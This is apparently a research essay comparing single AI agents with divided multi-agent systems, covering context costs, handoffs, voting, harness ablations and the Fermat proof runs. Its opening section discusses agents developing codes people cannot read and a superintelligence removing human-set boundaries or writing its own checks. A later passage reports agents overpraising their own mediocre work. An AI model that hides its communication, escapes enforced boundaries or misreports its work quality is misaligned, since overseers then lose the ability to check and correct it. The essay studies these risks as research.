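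Tomašev and colleagues think a market of agents might be safer than a single AGI because regulators can observe messages between agents more easily than the reasoning inside an agent. This advantage is smaller if the messages are hard to interpret, and Hyland and colleagues consider it an open problem that agents could develop compact codes people can't read. Safety also conflicts with usefulness, because the market is valuable for its ability to affect the outside world, and each connection that lets it do so is another way for harm to get out. People might not be able to check everything that passes through these connections.

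### Who keeps the boundaries in place

Most of these protections depend on the parts staying as people arranged them. If a superintelligence takes over the design work, as the narrow form of Alternative View 3 predicts, it could rearrange the parts. The boundaries people chose would then last only if the AI kept them or something outside the AI enforced them.

An AI might keep some boundaries because they are useful to it. Meyerson and Qiu may be right that an efficient superintelligence would divide its work, and it might also want to prevent conflict among the parts it had built. But these boundaries may not be where people want them for safety. A designer might have a small model read the courier websites to save computation, but that is no reason to hide the private records from the model. If the designer cared only about finding the cheapest courier, it would let the model see the records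 because of the discount.

An AI might also keep the boundaries because it had learned to respect people's wishes. Safety would then depend on the AI's aims, even though the boundaries were meant to protect people in case those aims were wrong.

If something outside an AI enforces a boundary, the AI can't change that boundary just by deciding to. Drexler separates the services that people use from the services that develop them, so a translator has no means of rewriting itself. Tomašev and colleagues would let overseers disable an AI's self-modification tools in an emergency. In both cases, somebody has to control what the AI developers' tools put into use. If a superintelligence writes both the new parts and the code that checks them, the enforcement is no longer outside it.

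Enforcement also has to apply to developers who don't want boundaries. Drexler thinks that people will probably build general, self-directed agents "unless actively prevented", and that advanced services would make this easier. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. In his essay on open agencies, he adds that making catastrophic goals impossible to achieve may take a level of human coordination that is hard to reach.

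Losing a boundary therefore leads to catastrophe only if the AI or someone using it would do enormous harm, the AI is capable enough to cause that harm, the boundary would have prevented it, and no other safeguard does. The boundary doesn't determine whether the AI's aims are good or harmful. Alternative View 3 describes one way the boundary could be lost.

Even if a superintelligence made every human-designed part unnecessary for performance, people might still have good reason to forbid it to remove some of them. A division that a system needs in order to work well doesn't have to be enforced, but it will disappear once a better design comes along. If a rule requires the division, it can survive for as long as someone enforces the rule, even when it is inefficient. For example, many banks require two people to approve a large payment. One person could do it faster, but the second approval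 still serves a purpose however quickly the first person works.

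## When dividing a task beats giving it to one agent

A rule that keeps an AI system in separate parts has little downside if the system would have worked better that way anyway. Theorems about whether dividing a system helps seem to conflict. Tran and Kiela proved, as did Ao and colleagues, that a single agent with all the information does at least as well as a group. Tang and colleagues proved that a group's advantage grows without limit as tasks get longer.

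Anchan and Sen trace much of the conflict to what each proof leaves out. The proofs in favour of one agent assume that the agent is as accurate with 40,000 tokens in its context as with 1,000. The proof in favour of groups includes no handoffs and ignores the resources that extra attempts use. Anchan and Sen account for both the accuracy lost in a long context and the loss at each handoff, so they can calculate how long a task must be before dividing it is worthwhile.

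### Two costs and a crossover

They treat a job as a chain of *L* steps, each a single call to a language model. The job succeeds only if every step does, and the steps fail independently. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is

*g* = −ln(1 − ε).

A 1 percent risk of failure is a loss of about 0.01. Using the logarithm lets us add losses instead of multiplying probabilities. A job with total loss *G* succeeds with probability e^(−*G*).

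The *attention tax* is the accuracy an agent loses as its context grows. Write *g*(*c*) for the loss of a step when the context holds *c* tokens. At step *t*, a single agent is reading the instructions, *c*₀ tokens long, plus *k* tokens for every step so far. A fresh agent reads only the instructions, a summary of *s* tokens and the records for one step. The attention tax at step *t* is the difference in loss:

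*a*ₜ = *g*(*c*₀ + *kt*) − *g*(*c*₀ + *s* + *k*).

The *handoff tax*, *h*, is the accuracy an agent loses by working from a summary instead of the full record. An experimenter can measure it by running the same steps twice, once from the record and once from the summary. The summary's shorter length itself helps accuracy, so Anchan and Sen use the curve *g*(*c*) to work out how much it helped and correct for it.

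Suppose every step gets a fresh agent. The first agent needs no summary, which leaves *L* − 1 handoffs, and dividing the work wins when

*a*₂ + *a*₃ + … + *a*_L > (*L* − 1)*h*.

Dividing a task wins only if short contexts save more accuracy than the handoffs lose. The attention tax never falls as the job goes on. If it eventually rises above *h*, dividing wins for all jobs beyond some length. Otherwise, one-step agents never win.

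When accuracy doesn't depend on context length, *g*(*c*) is flat. Every *aₜ* is then zero, handoffs bring only losses, and a single agent does at least as well as a divided system at any length. This is the case in which Tran and Kiela's conclusion holds. But even a small rise in the curve may change the answer. An agent that takes several steps incurs the loss from only one handoff and avoids some attention tax on each step, so dividing a task into longer stretches can outperform a single agent even where one-step agents never would.

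### The ledger in numbers

The ledger's token counts are still *c*₀ = 1,000, *k* = 400 and *s* = 300. Anchan and Sen add a handoff cost of 0.02 and a linear context curve, *g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*. They chose both as plausible values and did not measure them. With these values, a fresh agent fails on about 1 percent of transactions. The failure rate of a single agent handling every transaction reaches 5 percent by the 22nd and 19 percent by the 100th.

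For a straight line with slope λ, the crossover condition simplifies to

*L* > 2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*) = 2(0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5.

One agent should therefore handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and from 22 on a fresh agent for every transaction does better.

A fresh agent for every transaction is an extreme division, however, and it pays the handoff tax more often than it needs to. If each agent takes *m* steps, the handoff tax per step is *h*/*m*, while the average attention tax grows as λ*km*/2. On a long job, their sum is smallest at

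*m* = √(2*h* / (λ*k*)) = √(0.04 / 0.002) ≈ 4.5.

So each agent should take four or five transactions. Because of the square root, quadrupling *h* only doubles the best stretch length. The formula assumes that *h* doesn't change with stretch length, which may not hold if a longer stretch needs a fuller summary. The table gives the percent chance of a perfect ledger under the same assumptions.

| Transactions | One agent | One transaction per agent | Five transactions per agent |
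|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5 | 75.3 | 85.4 |
| 22 | 51.7 | 52.2 | 68.0 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 22.2 | 40.8 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 4.8 | 16.2 |

With well-placed handoffs, dividing the task helps on ledgers much shorter than 22 transactions. On these numbers, a single handoff halfway through is already worthwhile for a ledger of eight. But even with the best division, the agents get a ledger of 100 right only about one time in six.

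### Do long contexts really hurt?

The argument for dividing a task depends on models making more errors as their context grows, and Anchan and Sen collect the evidence that they do. Modarressi and colleagues found that 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens of context as with a short context. Du and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the context gets longer, even when the model locates the right passage. In a study by Sinha and colleagues, models did worse as a long task went on, partly because mistakes already in the context made further mistakes more likely. Hong and colleagues saw a decline across 18 models, but it was uneven and depended on the task. Most of this work is from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models may lose less accuracy as their context grows.

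How failure rates change with input length also depends on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, arithmetic problems preceded by varying amounts of irrelevant text. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5 and 6 percent up to 63,000 tokens. The instructions also asked for a final line in a set format, and the share of responses without it rose from zero to 25.5 percent. At the longest length, 51 responses lacked the line, but 47 of them still had the right number. Repeating the instruction next to the question might have fixed most of these omissions without dividing the task.

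### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then gave the same model real ledgers. Each starts with a balance of 50,000, which the agent updates after every transaction. Some entries release a hold or reverse a payment from three to twelve lines earlier and give only its reference number, so the agent has to find the amount in its context or in a predecessor's note.

The single agent kept one growing record. In the divided system, each agent processed five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both systems worked through the same 100 ledgers at each length, with up to 512 tokens of output per step.

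Irrelevant text had barely affected the model's arithmetic, but in this task every step depended on the record. Over 17,000 single-agent steps, the failure rate rose from 2.7 percent below 2,000 tokens to 71 percent above 36,000. On a separate set of ledgers, the handoff tax was 0.036, though with a 95 percent interval from −0.10 to 0.18. Anchan and Sen used the failure rates and the handoff tax to calculate that the divided system should start to outperform the single agent at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27.

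The next table compares their predictions with the results, as percentages of ledgers. A ledger counts as a success if the agents handled every scored transaction correctly and passed the balance on unchanged in every note. The scoring leaves out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed |
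|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 69 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 24 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

The divided system did better than the single agent at every length, and every prediction was within nine points of the result. When only the final balance was scored, the divided system was right 64 percent of the time at 20 transactions, compared with 49 percent for the single agent, and 10 percent of the time at 100 transactions, compared with 0 percent.

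The single agent's predictions are less impressive because the context curve came from those same runs. The divided system's success rates are a fairer test because they weren't used in the calculation. Even that test is imperfect, since Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis only after all the runs had finished.

The experiment also didn't test the predicted crossover at 10. All three lengths were above it, so the results can't show that a single agent wins on shorter ledgers. Runs on either side of 10 would test the crossover.

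Both systems had the same token limit per step, but notes did not count toward it. At 20 transactions, the divided system wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent, and notes made up almost all of the difference. At 100 transactions, the two wrote about the same amount, but the single agent read 2 million tokens per ledger, ten times as many as the divided system.

A stronger model can gain more than a weaker one from dividing a task well. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), one task required finding investors' transactions in long price tables. An expert's design with separate agents for each investor raised GPT-5's accuracy on it from 57.0 to 96.5 percent at a similar cost. The older GPT-4o gained half a percentage point from the same design, because it kept making retrieval and calculation errors even when the contexts were short.

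### Clearing the context counts as dividing

Anchan and Sen can count compaction, in which an agent writes itself a note and deletes the records, as decomposition because the crossover condition doesn't include the number of agents. An agent that does this incurs the same two penalties as a chain of fresh agents.

The same goes for a job with several independent branches, such as ten ledgers from ten shops. Keeping all ten in one context adds a loss that grows with the square of the total length. If the context is cleared between shops, the loss grows only in proportion to the number of shops, whether one agent or ten do the work. So the experiment is evidence for short contexts with good notes rather than for separate agents.

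### Copies that make the same mistakes

Several agents can also attempt the same step and vote, as in MAKER's million-move puzzle, but voting can't correct mistakes that the copies share.

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a simple rule. With probability ρ, all the copies give the same answer, right or wrong. Otherwise they answer independently. If each copy is wrong with probability ε, the chance that a vote among *N* copies is wrong is

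ρε + (1 − ρ) × (chance that most of *N* independent copies are wrong).

Adding more copies shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change ρε. If ε is 5.5 percent and ρ is 0.12, three copies cut the error to 1.4 percent and eleven cut it to about 0.7 percent, where it stays even if more are added. If the eleven copies were fully independent, their vote would be wrong about once in 100,000 questions.

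Voting's error floor depends on exactly how the agents' errors overlap. With the same average correlation but a less favorable pattern, the floor could be as high as 3.1 percent. A single agent that thinks for longer also has an error floor, since some mistakes persist however long it thinks. With a large enough budget, voting is more accurate if its floor is lower than the single agent's.

Letting the copies talk to each other doesn't remove the problem, and can make it worse. *PACE* reanalyses results by Choi and colleagues for 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 percent, and a simple vote on the five answers the agents gave before debating 74.7 percent. Across the nine studies in the audit, a group beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the group did no better than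 repeated sampling from one model.

*PACE* offers a simple explanation of how discussion can make a group of agents less accurate. Suppose each round of debate corrects 30 percent of the agents that are wrong and misleads 10 percent of those that are right. Accuracy then drifts towards 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75 percent, so debate helps a group that starts at 60 percent but harms one that starts at 90 percent. A similar effect may explain a result in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where accuracy on college physics peaked at two agents for one model and four for another, since shared errors alone would make accuracy level off rather than fall.

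### Comparisons under controlled conditions

Early reports of large gains from groups of agents often did not account for the extra computation. In 2025 Anthropic's parallel research system beat a single agent by 90.2 percent in internal tests. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained about 80 percent of the differences in performance, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

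*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to separate the two effects. It compares a single agent with four kinds of group: agents that work alone and pool their answers, subagents under an orchestrator, peers that debate, and a hybrid of the last two. The study ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all, with the same tools and prompts and roughly equal computing budgets.

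| Task | One agent, % solved | Best group, % solved | Relative change across the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 51.1 | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | −70% to −39% |

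Finance questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator needs only their findings. Crafting is harder to divide because it is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the item. A group assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although the first two jobs didn't need separate agents.

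Anchan and Sen's account would predict this pattern, because dividing a short sequence reduces the attention tax only a little, while every handoff still adds overhead. But Kim and colleagues didn't measure the attention tax or the handoff overhead, and their groups had a fixed number of members. An orchestrator that was allowed to leave the crafting job undivided could have avoided much of the loss, so the Minecraft result is stronger evidence against dividing every task than against letting a system choose when to divide.

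Combining different models in a team, an obvious way to reduce shared errors, helped little. On web research, teams that combined strong and weak models under an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower than teams made only of the stronger model. Debating teams that mixed models gained two points.

Kim and colleagues used all their results to derive a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether extra agents would help or hurt in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set, though each combination had only 20 tasks. The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than that score suggests, because it depends on an interaction between the number of agents and the single agent's score that is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks.

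Kim and colleagues later tried three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 solved 45 percent of the tasks alone and 48 percent in its best group. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36 to 50 percent, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48. Groups still helped all three, and the two models that scored lower alone gained more, as the rule predicts. But the full statistical model predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three, and it wasn't the best for any of them.

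In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested groups in a different setting, customer service. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with six small and mid-sized models. In each group, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a third agent advised on company policy. With the main simulated customer, the group never did better than the single agent, and it scored 28 points lower on average. In the two cases clearly below the 45 percent threshold, where the rule predicts that a group will help, the group scored 13 and 22 points lower.

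Part of the trouble was that this design made the orchestrator plan without seeing the definitions of the database tools. Only a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. When Yang and Shi later showed it the definitions, the share rose to 72 percent in a small trial, but they did not repeat the full experiment. The original result is strong evidence against that design and much weaker evidence against dividing customer service among agents at all.

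Some benefits of dividing a task are more consistent across models than others. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent at turning written requirements into formal system designs. With all three models tested, the teams produced more designs that obeyed the formal rules. Whether the teams' designs also captured the intended meaning more accurately depended on the model.

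### What a more capable model would change

The controlled comparisons all used models older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the formulas may be a better guide to a superintelligence than the scores. The point at which dividing a task becomes better depends on the ratio between the performance lost in handoffs and the rate at which a single agent's performance falls as its context grows. Greater capability could raise or lower that ratio.

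Suppose better models read long contexts so well that the slope in the ledger example falls to a tenth of its value, while the handoff tax stays the same. The crossover for one-transaction agents then moves from 22 transactions to 202, and a single agent becomes the better choice for most ledgers. Anchan and Sen predict this kind of shift as models get better at long contexts, if the handoff tax holds steady. If instead the handoff tax falls to a tenth of its value and the slope stays the same, the crossover moves to four transactions.

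If every loss in the example fell to a tenth of its size, the crossover would stay at 22. One agent would then get a ledger of 100 transactions right 34 percent of the time, while agents handling five transactions each would get it right 83 percent of the time. General improvement would make both systems better without determining which is better, and people would probably respond by assigning longer jobs.

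A flat curve would also blur the distinction. According to Anchan and Sen, a summary should grow until the attention another token takes up matches the value of the information it preserves. If extra tokens took up no attention, the best summary would be the complete record, and the fresh agent would be no different from the old one continuing.

In some fields, agents can already hand work to each other with almost no loss of information. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026, in Russian) describes how 1,000 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 28.7 hours. For the hardest part, about 750 of them worked through a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. A Lean statement specifies exactly what an agent has to prove, and once the checker accepts the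 proof, other agents can use the result without reading the proof. The article reports no attempt by a single agent with the same budget, so the run shows that a very fine division can work, but not whether it was necessary.

Most work has no such checker, but a superintelligence could get some of the same benefit by storing the full record outside the context. The agent working on line 83 of the ledger could then look up the charge on line 12 that its predecessor's summary left out, though it would first have to realize that there was something to look up.

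Researchers could track how the case for dividing tasks is changing by testing successive generations of a model on the same tasks. They would measure how quickly performance falls as the context grows and how much performance is lost when one agent hands work to another. A rise in the handoff loss relative to the rate of decline with context would favour using one agent, and a fall would favour using several. They could also measure the share of errors that copies of the model make together, which would show whether voting among the copies remains useful.

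Published long-context scores are a poor substitute. On one test of reasoning over long documents, Kim and colleagues list an estimated 45 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 57 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 66 for Gemini 3.0 Flash, but 76 for GPT-5 and 73 for the newer GPT-5.2. A single score can't show whether a model loses less accuracy as documents get longer or just reads better at every length, and it doesn't measure handoffs.

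The paired measurements are affordable. Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment used 309 million input tokens and cost about ten dollars with a small model. The same input would cost about $2,500 with Claude Fable 5.2, at the list price of $8 per million tokens given by Business Today. A model that strong would probably need much longer ledgers to make enough mistakes to measure, and the cost of running the single agent grows with the square of the ledger's length.

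## Whether better models have replaced human-designed structure so far

Developers can test whether a new model still needs the structure around it by removing one part at a time and seeing whether the results get worse. In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of doing this with a harness for building whole applications.

### One harness, three models

An earlier version of the harness ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early when its context seemed nearly full. Compaction didn't fix this, so the harness cleared the context completely between sessions and started a fresh agent with a written handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, so the engineer removed the resets.

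The engineer also added parts to deal with other faults. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then wrote the application one feature at a time, in stretches called sprints. Agents tend to praise their own work even when it is mediocre, so a separate evaluator tested the running program by clicking through it as a user would. The evaluator scored each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and failed the sprint if any score was too low. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed on what would count as finished.

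The engineer asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, once as a single agent and once in the harness. The single agent's program looked right, but the game ignored the player's input. The harness planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a game that the engineer could play until reaching a wall too high to jump. First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents* reports that the harness run took six hours and cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's.

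The same model clearly produced a better program with the harness than as a single agent. But the comparison used only one run of each, the harness's designer judged the results, and the single agent wasn't given further attempts to match the harness's spending.

The engineer first tried to simplify the harness by cutting it back radically, but quality fell and it was unclear which of the missing parts had mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and with the new model the sprints were unnecessary. The planner stayed, because without it the generator started building straight away and produced fewer features. The evaluator now ran only at the end.

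| Part of the harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context between sessions | Yes | No | No |
| One feature at a time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planner that writes the specification | No, the user wrote it | Yes | Yes |
| Separate evaluator | No | After every sprint | At the end |

The slimmer harness built a browser-based music-production program in about four hours for $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing.

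So the engineer removed two parts over three models, but also added two. The engineer concluded that the evaluator is worth using only on tasks the model can't do reliably alone, and that better models can do more tasks alone. On this view, better models change which harnesses are interesting without narrowing the range. That is plausible, but the engineer designs harnesses and doesn't report running the slimmer harness on the older model. Some of the apparent progress in the model could therefore be due to the original harness having been too elaborate from the start.

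### Why the value of structure can rise and then fall

A better test would run the same harnesses, including a minimal one with little more than a command line, on several generations of models. If human design were losing its value, the gap between the best harness and the minimal one would shrink as models improved. In Harness-Bench, a benchmark cited by McAteer (2026) in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, one model scored from 52.4 to 76.2 on the same 106 tasks, depending on the harness. The choice of harness still mattered a great deal for that model, but results from a single model can't show whether that gap is shrinking.

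Two smaller studies did keep a design fixed while changing the model, and they found opposite results. In Gowda's test of a 3D editor, moving work out of the model and into ordinary code raised the smallest model's score by 58 points and Claude Fable's by one. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, an expert's design for a finance task barely changed GPT-4o's score but added 10 points for the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 39.5 for GPT-5.

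Differences in the models' abilities help explain these results. Claude Fable scored 89 percent on the editor without help, so it had little room to improve. GPT-5 alone scored only 57 percent on the finance task, although it could do the individual parts well, while GPT-4o made mistakes even on the parts.

In McAteer's example, an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes a 20-step task only about 36 percent of the time. This is roughly what went wrong in 2023 with AutoGPT and BabyAGI, early programs that let a model run on its own. Now suppose added structure, such as a reviewer, catches half of the errors at every step.

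| Steps the model gets right | Length of task | Success without the reviewer | Success with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 steps | 0.1% | 4% |
| 95% | 20 steps | 36% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 20 steps | 98% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 2,000 steps | 14% | 37% |

On the 20-step task, the reviewer helps the middling model a lot but barely helps the weak or strong one. On a task a hundred times as long, though, it adds 23 points for the strong model. Human-designed structure will therefore seem to become obsolete on a single fixed task as models improve, even though its value may not decline at all on the hardest tasks people attempt. This calculation assumes that the reviewer always catches half of the errors. A reviewer built on the same model might catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as the model improves, because it would share the model's blind spots.

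### The end of the SQL Specialist

Hand-written job titles have held up worse than any other kind of human-designed structure. *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 3)* (2026), a developer's account of two years of building agents, describes starting over about every six months. In December 2024 the developer was chaining together fragile, single-subject agents. By July 2025 the design had been reduced to orchestrators and workers. By January 2026 a general-purpose harness was good enough for about 90 percent of uses.

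Engineers used to write roles such as "The SQL Specialist" by hand. The developer now sees three general kinds of agent: a planner, an executor that carries out the plan, and temporary helpers that either of them can start. The agent that starts a helper writes its instructions at that moment. This is one person's experience, but it fits what Sutton's Bitter Lesson would predict for roles copied from human offices.

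McAteer traces the same process through changes in the models. In 2022 developers had to prompt a model to alternate between reasoning, acting and looking at the result. Training later built much of this into the models, and engineers deleted the code and prompts that it had made redundant. Old instructions can also remain in use, and Anthropic's official guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, covers instructions written for earlier models separately.

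Developers still use several agents. The planner and the temporary helpers remain separate, but a model now decides what most of them do.

### One theorem, checked twice

The clearest case of agents taking over their own organization comes from two Anthropic runs in which agents had to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995.

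Dozens of agents did this in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026, according to Anthropic's technical account. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, directed them with occasional instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. They worked on Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. Its map of the project let agents look up which unproved pieces were ready for work. It also kept a plain-language description of every statement so that agents could find and reuse results. In the failed attempts before the platform, agents had also repeated each other's work, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research group. Anthropic says those attempts still supplied about 7 percent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

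*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, which Anthropic deliberately carried out without the platform or the researcher's guidance.

| | 11-day run | 28.7-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Record of the work | Prove2Me | A general database, organized by the agents |
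| Guidance during the run | Occasional instructions from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 2 million |

People still made several decisions in advance. They supplied a list of 60 statements to prove, which were the theorem itself and 59 milestones toward it. They appointed one lead and 999 helpers, told the lead to split up the work, and told the helpers to expect tasks from the lead. They also chose the tools. When a single shared machine kept running out of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents, they gave each agent its own small virtual machine.

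The agents worked out the rest. Within ten minutes the lead had set up five tables in the database, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work, according to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа*. The lead's first division of labour was a crude, even split of 999 helpers among 60 statements, with 16 or 17 on each.

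After 27 minutes the team had proved three statements, and the lead changed its approach. It postponed 47 statements that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly everyone to the other ten, which they proved in about 70 minutes. Later, helpers began to create subtasks and claim them without waiting for orders. One agent had estimated a less than 1 percent chance of finishing the hardest part, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. The team proved it at hour 28.4, after the lead moved most of the helpers onto it.

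The five tables did much the same job as the platform's map of the project, since they recorded what needed doing, who was doing it and what was finished. The agents still relied on a shared record, but they had built it themselves. This counts against the expectation that structure will disappear when humans stop designing it.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the better model. The second team began with the definitions it needed and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had proved, and it had far more agents. The list of milestones also divided the task, and that division is often the hardest to find. Running the older model with the same starting material and no platform would show how much the model contributed. Martin calls the run a toy experiment.

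### New problems at larger scales

In June 2025 Anthropic argued that once agents are intelligent enough, working in groups becomes vital for improving their performance further. Large teams have since become more common. In one Anthropic trial, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. They produced 100,000 lines for about $20,000 without active human intervention, and the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

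But large teams of agents also have problems that a single agent doesn't. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that when two agents had changed the same code, they were bad at resolving the conflict and tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon their own. Its engineers added a neutral agent to settle these conflicts. Files that many agents edited also grew too large, because every agent added a little and none was responsible for keeping them small. The engineers let agents flag an oversized file, and the system then blocks further additions to it.

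Both remedies are recent human designs, but they are quite unlike a list of job titles. As models have taken over deciding who does what, engineers have put more of their effort into what the agents share, such as machines, databases and rules for merging work. A superintelligence could presumably design these too, but for now people tend to discover the need for them when a large run breaks down.

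### Letting a program search for the design

Researchers have also tried to automate the design of agent systems, with the kind of loop that AlphaEvolve uses for algorithms. A model proposes systems, and those that score well on sample problems guide its next proposals.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) described an early example of a model designing agent systems. The model wrote each new system as code after reading an archive of earlier designs and their scores. Hu and colleagues reported that the best designs beat hand-made ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 on a mathematics test.

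The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own harness while the underlying model stayed the same. The agent's score on a standard test of software repair rose from 20 to 50 percent. Its changes included better tools for editing files and a way to compare several candidate repairs. Because it started out very plain, the agent was partly reinventing things that human engineers already used.

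Kimi K2.5's developers trained the orchestrator instead of searching through designs. On a test of finding obscure facts online, the model scored 60.6 percent alone and 78.4 percent with subagents. But a single agent with a method for managing its context scored 74.9 percent, so it achieved about four fifths of the gain without subagents. The developers also reported that subagents could make the work up to 4.5 times faster, which context management can't do.

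### Six frameworks against a simple vote

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, by Jwalapuram and colleagues, is much less favorable to automated design. It tests six frameworks, including the 2024 system by Hu and colleagues and MAS-Orchestra, a 2026 system whose orchestrator learned by trial and reward. It compares them with a very simple baseline, which asks one model the same question five times and takes the most common answer. The tests include graduate-level science, very hard mathematics, software repair and web research, and use models up to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

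The simple vote did better in almost every case, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was the hard mathematics, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the frameworks.

Jwalapuram and colleagues then looked inside the designs to see why they did so badly:

- In one framework, a team of supposedly different experts agreed at once in more than 90 percent of cases with GPT-5. Calling every member simply an assistant worked slightly better, at 54.4 percent against 53.4.
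- Another searched for better designs over five rounds, but its verifier mostly picked answers from the start of the list. Those from the later rounds made up less than 15 percent of its choices.
- A third, AFlow, produced 14 final designs, and half of them just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. The search had rediscovered the simple vote, and four of these seven did worse than the original.
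- MAS-Orchestra chose debate or self-criticism for nearly every problem. It used debate more often on the science questions than on the harder mathematics.

The finance task was meant to give the frameworks a fair chance, because it divides naturally into parts. Each problem is to find which investor could first, or last, have reached a given profit or loss, using price tables for several companies and the trades of several investors. In the expert's design, one agent turns the question into a fixed form. A second agent then looks up the relevant prices for each investor and a third does the calculations, in parallel for all investors. Ordinary code assigns the work and picks the investor who was first or last.

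This design brought GPT-5 to 96.5 percent and cost about as much as the simple vote. The largest gain from any of the six frameworks with GPT-5 was 6 points, at nearly twice the cost.

Part of the explanation may be that the searches had little data to work with. The finance task set aside only 16 problems for trying out designs. GPT-5 was right about 57 percent of the time, so chance alone would typically move a score on 16 problems by 12 points either way, and a real improvement of five points would amount to less than one extra correct answer. A search that keeps the highest-scoring design will therefore often keep the luckiest one. But a design as good as the expert's would have got about 15 of the 16 right and stood out, so the searches probably never tried anything like it.

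The comparison favours the expert in one respect, because the same researchers created both the task and the expert's design, so they knew exactly how the problem divided into parts. The result is good evidence that people who understand a task can beat a generic search, but weaker evidence that they would beat a capable model that had studied the task equally closely.

It is also evidence about 2025 models. The lead agent in the second Fermat run noticed that its even split was working badly and replaced it within half an hour, the kind of adjustment MAS-Orchestra failed to make. This is a reason to expect newer models to be better at design. But nobody gave an expert-designed team the same statements and budget, so we don't know how close the lead came to a good division.

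### Ability and authority

Every part of a harness that better models have made redundant so far made up for something the model did badly. Other parts have a different purpose, such as limiting what the model is allowed to do. A firm with a flawless accountant would not need someone to plan the accountant's work or catch mistakes, but it would still decide which accounts the accountant could pay from.

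Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, puts this second kind of structure in its own layer, for verification and governance. This layer controls which actions may go ahead and what the system may store in memory. Gu separates the model from this layer and from its memory, context, tools and order of work. Developers can change the layer or switch it off without touching the model. Gu classifies the parts but does not measure how much each one matters.

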